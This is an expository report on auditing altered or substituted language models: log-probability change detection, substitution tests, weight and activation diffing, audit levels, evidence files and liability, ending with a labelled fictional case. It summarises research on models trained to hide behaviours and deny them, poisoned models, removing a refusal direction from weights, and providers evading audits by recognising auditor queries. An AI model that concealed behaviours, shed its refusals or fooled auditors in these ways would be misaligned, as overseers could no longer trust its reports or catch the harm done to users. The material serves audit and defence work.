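With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected changes such as quantization and watermarking 77.4% of the time in the median case. It detected a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights much less often. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial interfaces to Llama models. The test checks for any difference in output, so the flagged models weren't necessarily worse.

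Later methods are more sensitive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", ask for one token and track the average log-probabilities returned. On a benchmark of small changes, their method had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for model equality testing. The AUC is the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. Their method could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

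LoRA adapters were harder to detect. In one small model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one full fine-tuning step. Of the interfaces that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 23% returned log-probabilities.

When an interface returns only text, the auditor can use prompts for which two tokens are almost tied. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) explains why these prompts are so sensitive to small changes in the model. Suppose two tokens have equal scores and a change to the model raises one by 0.01. At a temperature of 0.001, that token becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other, so the model almost always picks it. The paper's test reached an AUC of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year, while model equality testing reached 0.61 at a similar cost. In 23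 days of monitoring 53 live interfaces, the test found eight lasting changes, one of which matched a provider's public notice that it had replaced the model.

A test with an AUC of 0.9 can still make many errors. Hourly monitoring means 8,760 tests a year, so a threshold with a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 88 false alarms. These tests are more useful for deciding when to investigate than for proving that a model changed.

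A provider might also send only some requests to a different model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposed a test for such partial substitution. But honest providers use different temperatures, penalties and default prompts, which also change the answers. In *API-TAIL* (2026), TokenRhythm Technologies, which developed a rival test, adapted the rank-based test and model equality testing to allow for these differences. Neither adapted test ever detected a 10% substitution in 200 requests.

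API-TAIL measures how unlikely each answer is under the claimed model, adjusts for the overall temperature, and counts the answers that are still very unlikely. The table shows how often it detected substitutes for one model, Qwen3.8-27B, with 200 ordinary requests.

| Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
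| Previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Previous release, from the developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last row matters most because an altered model is often closely related to its original. A pass may mean only that the two models write similar text. A provider can also cheat by recognising the auditor's queries and sending only those to the right model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that text-based tests withstand only some evasions, and that log-probabilities give stronger guarantees where available.

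### Rerunning the tests and adding new ones

Once the auditor has identified the models, they rerun a random sample of the company's paired tests. For example, the auditor might repeat 300 of the 2,200 billing questions on both models, using the company's settings. A few results will differ even if the company reported its results honestly. At the rates that Kübler and colleagues measured when rerunning an unchanged model, about four to eight answers per model would switch between right and wrong. Thirty differences would need an explanation, such as a different answer filter or the wrong model file.

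Rerunning the tests can reveal misreporting, but not whether engineers tuned the model to the questions. To check for tuning, the auditor needs questions from the same slices that the company has never seen. With 500 new questions and 14% churn, the smallest margin the auditor can realistically test is about 4.2 points. The new test therefore can't confirm a two-point claim by itself, though it could expose a large gap between scores on familiar and unfamiliar questions. The auditor should send the questions through ordinary customer accounts and replace them afterwards, because the company may record every prompt.

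New questions still cover only the functions the auditor thought to test. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare two models' answers and describe systematic differences. This worked about as well as a method that examined internal features. *AuditBench* (2026) provides harder cases. Its 56 models were each trained to have a hidden behaviour, such as deferring to users, and not to admit it when asked. An automated auditor did best with tools that generated varied prompts, although tools for examining the model's internals sometimes helped.

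### Inspecting the difference

An auditor who has the weights from before and after the change can check some claims exactly by subtracting one set from the other. If the company says it changed only layers 10 to 12, the difference must be zero everywhere else. If it says it merged a rank-8 adapter, the difference in each affected matrix can have at most eight independent directions, apart from rounding errors.

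The auditor can also measure how large the change was. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, divides the size of the change by the size of the original weight matrix, then checks whether the original's main directions remain. These measurements show where to look but can't establish that a change was harmless, since even a rank-one edit can ruin a model.

Working out what a change does is much harder. *Watch the Weights* (2025) extracts the strongest directions in the difference between the original and altered models' weights, then monitors activity along them while the model runs. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averages the difference between the two models' activations on ordinary text, then looks for tokens related to that difference. For example, if engineers had fine-tuned a model only on false claims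 about baking, words about baking might appear. But *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that this second method gets worse when the training data also contain unrelated material, as companies' training data usually do. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that nobody has compared the weight-based and activation-based methods on the same task.

An auditor can use a crosscoder, which learns a shared dictionary of internal features for the original and altered models, to find features that only one of them has. This method can report false differences and miss real ones. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that fine-tuning can rotate a feature's direction, making an old feature look new. Even a feature that is new may have no influence on the model's answers. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) found that existing crosscoders weren't sensitive enough to the subtle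 changes that narrow fine-tuning makes.

AI agents can now inspect weights too. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra examined small language models without running them. In all ten runs, it flagged a model poisoned during its original training, but it flagged one poisoned by later fine-tuning in only seven. The second case is closer to what an auditor of an altered model faces. The models were also far smaller than a commercial assistant.

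### An edit that stays while its effect fades

Weights and behaviour can also give conflicting evidence. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, removed the direction for refusal from the weights of five open models, which cut their average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. They then fine-tuned the models on an ordinary set of instructions and answers, in which about 0.1% of the answers were refusals, and the refusal rate rose to 61%. On average, the edit lost 69% of its effect, although fine-tuning reversed less than 1% of the change it had made to the weights.

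Glass and colleagues calculated the fraction of the edit E that the later update U reversed, using −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖². Suppose the edit was (−2, 0) and the fine-tuning update was (0.01, 1). The update is about half as large as the edit but reverses only 0.02/4, or 0.5%, of it. The refusals must have returned in some other way, which they did not identify.

How much of the effect survived depended on the later training. After reinforcement learning on a different dataset, the refusal rate was still only 7%. An edit to shorten answers mostly survived both kinds of training, though ordinary fine-tuning removed most of its effect in two of the five models.

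An auditor needs to check both the weights and the behaviour of an altered model. An auditor who looked only at the weights would find the edit in place and might certify an effect that had mostly gone. Testing only behaviour can also mislead. SOLAR-10.7B refused 60% of harmful requests originally and 62% after the edit and fine-tuning, but its weights still contained nearly the whole edit, so its other functions could differ from the original's. The support company should therefore retest for flattery as well as side effects whenever it fine-tunes its edited assistant.

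### When evidence expires

An audit describes a system at one moment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds.

| Finding | When it lapses |
|---|---|
| The deployed file contains only the recorded change | The file's hash changes |
| No billing slice lost more than two points | The model, instructions or serving software changes, or customers start asking different questions |
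| The model passed on unseen questions | The company learns the questions and alters the model again |
| The interface serves the audited model | The provider can switch models at any time, so this needs continuous monitoring |

A fixed expiry date is also useful, because some changes go unnoticed. In their log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes in 42.8 interface-years of monitoring, or 0.86 a year per interface. If changes came at random at that rate, 58% of interfaces would change at least once in the year after an audit. The rate varied widely between providers, and none of OpenAI's 19 interfaces showed a change. Two providers that the researchers contacted about suspected changes declined to give details.

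### Who should do the audit

Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels for audits of companies that develop the most capable models. Their cost estimates are rough, with "very high uncertainty".

| Level | Duration | Main access | Estimated cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Interface and limited internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice |
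| 2 | Months | Some internals, logs and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in anything the auditors didn't sample |
| 3 | Several years | All weights and continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Continuous | Hardware checks and unannounced inspections as well | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to evade detection |

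They recommend level 1 as a baseline and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible. These audits cover safety and security across a whole company, so even an audit at one of the higher levels would not show that an edit preserved the assistant's billing skills unless the auditors tested those skills. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models and could benefit from more demand for audits.

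For a company that changes an adapter every month, even a level 1 audit of each change would cost far too much. The company could instead pay for one thorough audit of its release procedure, automate the hash checks and paired tests, and have the auditor examine a few releases chosen at random. The auditor would need to understand statistics, model internals and the company's field, and one person rarely knows all three. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia, and that an accreditation programme check their competence.

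Companies may object that an audit exposes trade secrets or customers' data. Auditors can limit this risk by working on the company's premises, letting only a few people see the most sensitive material, and publishing a redacted report. But an auditor who can't see the question-by-question results because of confidentiality should state in the report that nobody independent has checked them.

Payment is a harder problem, because an auditor who often gives failing results may lose clients to a more lenient one. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also want standard contracts that make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor, and a separate body to oversee the auditors. From level 3 up, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

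In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could examine an update before its release and see the versions that failed, which outside auditors rarely can. But they might grow close to the staff whose work they judge, so it matters who pays them and whether they can publish findings without the company's consent. The pledges concern the developers' own work, so another company that alters a released model would still have to find its own auditor.

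## What should a deployer have to show?

Once a company finds an auditor, it has to give the auditor something to check. The law mostly lets the company choose what that is, so what a deployer should have to show is still debatable.

### Publishing the margin and the results

Singh's proposal would require the fewest resources. Companies would declare a margin of acceptable change before testing, then publish the original and altered models' results on every question. Outsiders could then check the claim or extend the test.

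Individual results also expose mistakes that averages hide. Singh found that a public leaderboard had scored some compressed models and their originals on different questions, so their scores weren't directly comparable.

The deployer has to set the margin first because the choice of margin can decide the verdict. For part of the audit of published claims, Singh treated each developer's largest reported loss as its margin, which raised the number of tests that looked too small from one to five. Singh later withdrew that reading because those losses were measured results, not limits the developers had set.

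Publishing the questions can ruin them for later use, since other developers may train on them. The company can immediately publish its margins and the number of answers gained and lost on each slice. Once it has retired the questions, it can release those that contain no customers' data.

### Releasing only what passes

Disclosure alone would let a company release a worse model as long as it published the results. Zhang and colleagues would allow release only if every slice passes a non-inferiority test, and would otherwise keep the original model. They also simulated a looser rule, releasing a model whenever its measured loss is within the margin on every slice. When the true loss was slightly beyond the margin on one of 32 slices, this rule released the harmful model 41% of the time.

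Requiring every slice to pass can block a change that does more good than harm. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg discuss when a company that modifies a model should take on the legal duties of the model's provider. They would treat a change as minor if it improves several kinds of risk and worsens only one, provided the improvements matter most for the system's purpose. By the same reasoning, a change that makes an assistant flatter far less but slightly worsens its French might be worthwhile. The company can allow for this by setting a wider margin for French, but it should have to do so before the test.

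Passing the test can also give a deployer too much confidence. The 5% error rate is how often the procedure would release a given harmful model, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it is not the share of released models that are harmful. Suppose a company tests 100 altered models on one slice each, and 90 have lost slightly more than the margin while 10 are intact. At 80% power, it would release on average about 8 of the intact models and up to 4.5 of the harmful ones, so more than a third of its releases could be harmful. The company should therefore screen out weak candidates on separate data first and report how many failed the final test.

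Engineers may also learn to protect the named slices while performance on everything else gets worse. Testing new questions from the same slices won't reveal this. A reviewer can make this strategy harder by choosing one or two extra slices after the engineers have frozen the model.

### Testing again, and bringing in outsiders

An approved system can change without any decision by the deployer. Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026) warns that a vendor may substitute a new model, gain access to more customer information or switch on features that the original review did not cover. Existing contracts may not require adequate notice. The article advises companies to reassess material changes and to keep each notice with the decision that followed.

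Repeated testing raises the chance that a harmful version will eventually pass. If a company proposed a slightly harmful version every month and tested each at the 5% level, it could have up to a 46% chance of releasing at least one within a year. Zhang and colleagues suggest dividing a fixed error budget among the planned releases, which makes each test stricter and so requires a larger sample.

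Weekly checks of eight slices at the 5% level would also raise about 21 false alarms a year. An ordinary alarm should prompt an investigation, but a single leaked card number should be enough to take the altered model out of service.

India's guidelines already call for outside audits above the lowest risk tier. The case for them is that the company chooses the slices, the margins and the scoring, and also profits from the release. But auditors are scarce. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) make a similar point in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. If many more companies had to produce them, regulators would have less time for each, and there might not be enough qualified experts to write them.

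Mandatory outside audits therefore make the most sense where an undetected loss of capability could cause serious or permanent harm. In other cases, an independent reviewer inside the company can do the audit.

### What belongs in the evidence file

A deployer should be able to produce a file with nine items, though other companies will have to supply some of them.

| Item | Why the file needs it | Who supplies it |
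|---|---|---|
| Identity of both models | Results for one version may not hold for another, and tracing a fault requires the original | Developer for the original, modifier for the altered model, deployer for instructions and settings |
| Purpose of the change | A benefit has to justify the risk | Modifier |
| Functions it may affect | General benchmarks miss many side effects | Modifier, using the developer's list of known weaknesses |
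| Protected functions and margins, dated before testing | Otherwise the company can fit the limits to the results | Deployer |
| Paired results with churn | Gains can hide losses in an average | Deployer, or the modifier using the deployer's questions |
| Safety behaviour under adversarial prompts | Ordinary requests can miss weakened refusals | Modifier for general attacks, deployer for attacks on its own tools and data |
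| What nobody tested | Readers may take silence for a pass | Each party for its own part |
| Fallback | A failed test changes little if the company can't go back | Deployer, with the original kept available by its supplier |
| Monitoring after release | Customers and software change | Deployer |

A deployer also needs a separate test of whether the change achieved its purpose. Because each margin permits a small loss, an altered model could pass on every slice and still be slightly worse on all of them. The support company therefore has to show that its assistant flatters less, and it must separately test any claim that the assistant has improved overall.

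The list of what nobody tested should be specific. A Polish customer can learn what the company doesn't know from "no questions in Polish and no conversations longer than twenty messages", but not from "further testing may be needed".

The company should rehearse the fallback before it needs it. It should also record what restoring the original assistant can't undo, such as refunds the altered one has already paid out.

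### Dividing the work

The most workable principle is that each party documents what it controls. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), an analysis of the EU AI Act, applies this to a deployer that fine-tunes someone else's model. The deployer has to document its own fine-tuning data and the material its system retrieves, but not the web text used to train the original model. Hacker and Holweg divide testing in a similar way, with the developer testing the original model on standard benchmarks and the company that customises it testing the altered version in its intended use.

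This leaves open who should warn that a kind of modification is risky. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data weakened a model's safeguards. A modifier with access only to an interface might not notice the damage or be able to repair it. The developer can't foresee everything its customers will do, but Williams and colleagues would still require it to assess likely modifications and identify those that create unacceptable risks. It should pass on what it learns, including which safeguards failed.

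If an altered model causes harm, Hacker and Holweg would assign liability according to what caused it. If the altered model gives a dangerous answer in 30 of 1,000 runs and the original never does, the modifier would be liable. If the original gives the answer just as often, its developer would be liable, and if both the original and the change contribute, the two may be liable together. Hacker and Holweg make an exception for developers that fail to warn of known limitations. That exception should apply when the developer knew that ordinary fine-tuning would break the model's safeguards, even if the original never gives the dangerous answer.

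Anyone making this comparison needs a working copy of the original model. Hacker and Holweg therefore propose a voluntary repository of unmodified models. A new law could presume that a developer's model was at fault if the developer had deposited no copy and provided no other evidence.

A deployer that can use a model only through an interface can still run a paired test, but it needs to use both versions at the same time. Its contract should require advance notice of any change, a fixed name for each version, and a few weeks in which both remain available. If it learns of a change only on the day of the switch, it can compare the new model only with answers it saved from the old one. It should save answers to a set of questions reserved for this comparison anyway.

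The supplier may also retire the original model, which removes the fallback. The support company could then send affected questions to its staff or switch that function off. If a supplier refuses to give notice of changes, the deployer can't promise that its test results still apply and shouldn't use the model where an unnoticed loss of capability could seriously hurt someone.

### Should small changes carry lighter duties?

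A rule based on the size of the edit would be easy to apply. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes counting fine-tuning towards the legal threshold for the largest models only when it uses more than 15% of the computing used in the original training, which would spare individuals, small organisations and research centres. The EU already spares fine-tuning that uses less than a third of the original computing from model-provider duties (CMS, *General-purpose AI models*).

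Williams and colleagues give the best argument for restraint. Compliance costs burden small firms most, and some might leave the market or ignore the rules, so heavy duties could strengthen the largest companies. They would start with voluntary guidance and with duties on the original developers, and would regulate modifiers only if enough harm still occurred. They also note that proven cases of harm from modified models are surprisingly scarce, possibly in part because harm is hard to trace to a modification. Better records would make it easier to trace.

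The main objection to a size rule, which Hacker and Holweg share, is that very small edits can do serious harm. A size rule also gives companies a reason to choose a method that falls outside it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a deployer might steer a system with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, then argue that it had made no substantial modification, even if the effect was the same.

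Measured behaviour would be a better guide. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposal to decide whether a modified model counts as new by how much its behaviour has changed. But a company can learn that only by testing the model, so this measure can't be used to decide beforehand how much testing to require.

The likely consequences of a failure are easier to judge in advance. Hacker and Holweg would keep the EU's compute threshold but add "consequence scanning", a structured review of what could go wrong. Someone who modifies a model could count as a provider under either test. For example, connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would rarely matter, but connecting it to the files of a nuclear oversight agency could, even though neither connection changes the model's weights.

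How much a deployer has to show should depend on how severe the harm from the use could be, whether anyone can reverse it, and how many people it could reach. Reversibility depends partly on whether anyone notices the harm. A customer can challenge a refused refund, but a job applicant may never find out that a recruitment system wrongly ranked them low.

| Possible harm | Example | What the deployer should show |
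|---|---|---|
| Slight, easily reversed, few people | Drafting internal emails | Both versions, the purpose, a short regression test and a fallback |
| Moderate, mostly reversible, many people | Customer support | The full evidence file, checked by an independent reviewer inside the company |
| Severe or hard to reverse | Suggesting medicine doses | The full evidence file and an outside audit before release |

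One objection is that companies will play down the possible harm from their own products. It would help to require written reasons, publish examples for common uses, and assign doubtful cases to the higher level. Regulators could also keep a size threshold as a second trigger, so that a very large edit raises the duty but a small one never lowers it.

A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that this approach could delay useful fixes, because even a corrected sentence in a medicine tool's instructions would require extensive testing. Automated tests shorten the wait, and the company can switch off a dangerous function in the meantime, but some harmless improvements will still reach patients later than they could have.

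Small firms should get help with the cost of testing, but they should not be exempt, because a two-person company can alter a medical tool as badly as a large one can. A supplier that sells the same altered model to fifty shops can run the common tests once and share the results, so each shop only has to test its own policies. A firm with little data can also declare a wider margin, which weakens its claim but shows customers how weak it is.

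### A fictional case: the support assistant

The company and results in this case are invented. The support company steers its assistant's weights to make it flatter customers less. Before the final test, it names eight slices and sets a margin of 0.02, or two points, for each. It estimates a churn of 0.05 from a small pilot.

That is close to the 4.8% median for the vendor's recent compressed models in Singh's data, but well below the 12% median for all of them. The company therefore also works out what the higher figure would require.

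With a churn of 0.05 and about 773 questions, a slice has an 80% chance of passing if the model has lost nothing. But all eight slices have to pass. If their results are independent, the chance of that is 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so the company would probably reject the model even though it had lost nothing.

To have an 80% chance that every slice passes, each slice needs a 97.2% chance of passing, which takes about 1,590 questions per slice if the slices' results are independent. About 1,625 per slice are enough whatever the correlation.

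| Plan | Questions per slice | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 80% power for each slice separately | 773 | 6,184 |
| 80% power for all eight together | 1,590 | 12,720 |
| The same, with a churn of 12% | 3,816 | 30,528 |
| The same as the second row, with a 5% error budget shared by twelve monthly releases | about 2,600 | about 20,800 |

Marking the answers may cost more than the computing. If checking one pair of answers takes a minute, 12,720 pairs take 212 hours. Software can skip pairs in which both models give the same refund period or the same instructions, since those pairs can't affect the difference between the models. If that leaves one pair in ten, the marking takes about 21 hours.

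The support company tests 1,600 new questions on each slice.

| Slice | Answers lost | Answers gained | Loss in points | Upper limit in points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 41 | 39 | 0.1 | 1.0 | Passes |
| Refunds | 36 | 44 | −0.5 | 0.4 | Passes |
| Technical faults | 40 | 42 | −0.1 | 0.8 | Passes |
| Account changes | 38 | 36 | 0.1 | 1.0 | Passes |
| Cancellations | 35 | 33 | 0.1 | 1.0 | Passes |
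| Questions in French | 44 | 34 | 0.6 | 1.5 | Passes |
| Upset customers | 45 | 37 | 0.5 | 1.4 | Passes |
| Corrections from company documents | 58 | 26 | 2.0 | 2.9 | Fails |

The average loss is only 0.36 points, so a company that checked only the average would have released the altered model. This company keeps the original in service. It may say that the altered assistant accepted corrections from company documents less often, with an estimated loss of 2.0 points and a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 2.9. It may not say that the loss exceeds two points, because the interval includes smaller losses. It also may not drop the slice, widen the margin or advertise the seven passes as proof that the assistant is intact.

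The engineers reduce the steering strength and freeze a new version. The company tests it on another 12,800 questions, and this time every upper limit is below two points. In a separate test, the assistant gives in to mistaken customers 31% of the time, down from 52%. The adversarial tests find no new failures. The company reports those results separately because hand-picked attacks aren't a random sample.

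Two attempts at the 5% level carry a combined risk of up to 10%, unless the company planned from the start to use 2.5% for each. It planned no such split, so an honest announcement would read:

"The new assistant gives in to mistaken customers less often. We compared it with the old one on questions from September's customer conversations, divided into eight named groups, and allowed a loss of up to two points in each group. Our first version failed this test and the second passed. Over two attempts, our procedure had at most a 10% chance of releasing a version with a loss of more than two points in any group. About one answer in twenty changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. We did not test Polish or conversations longer than twenty messages."

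The company may not say that the change has no side effects, or that there is a 90% chance the assistant is safe. If its supplier replaces the underlying model in November, the company has to withdraw the claim until the new version passes its own test.
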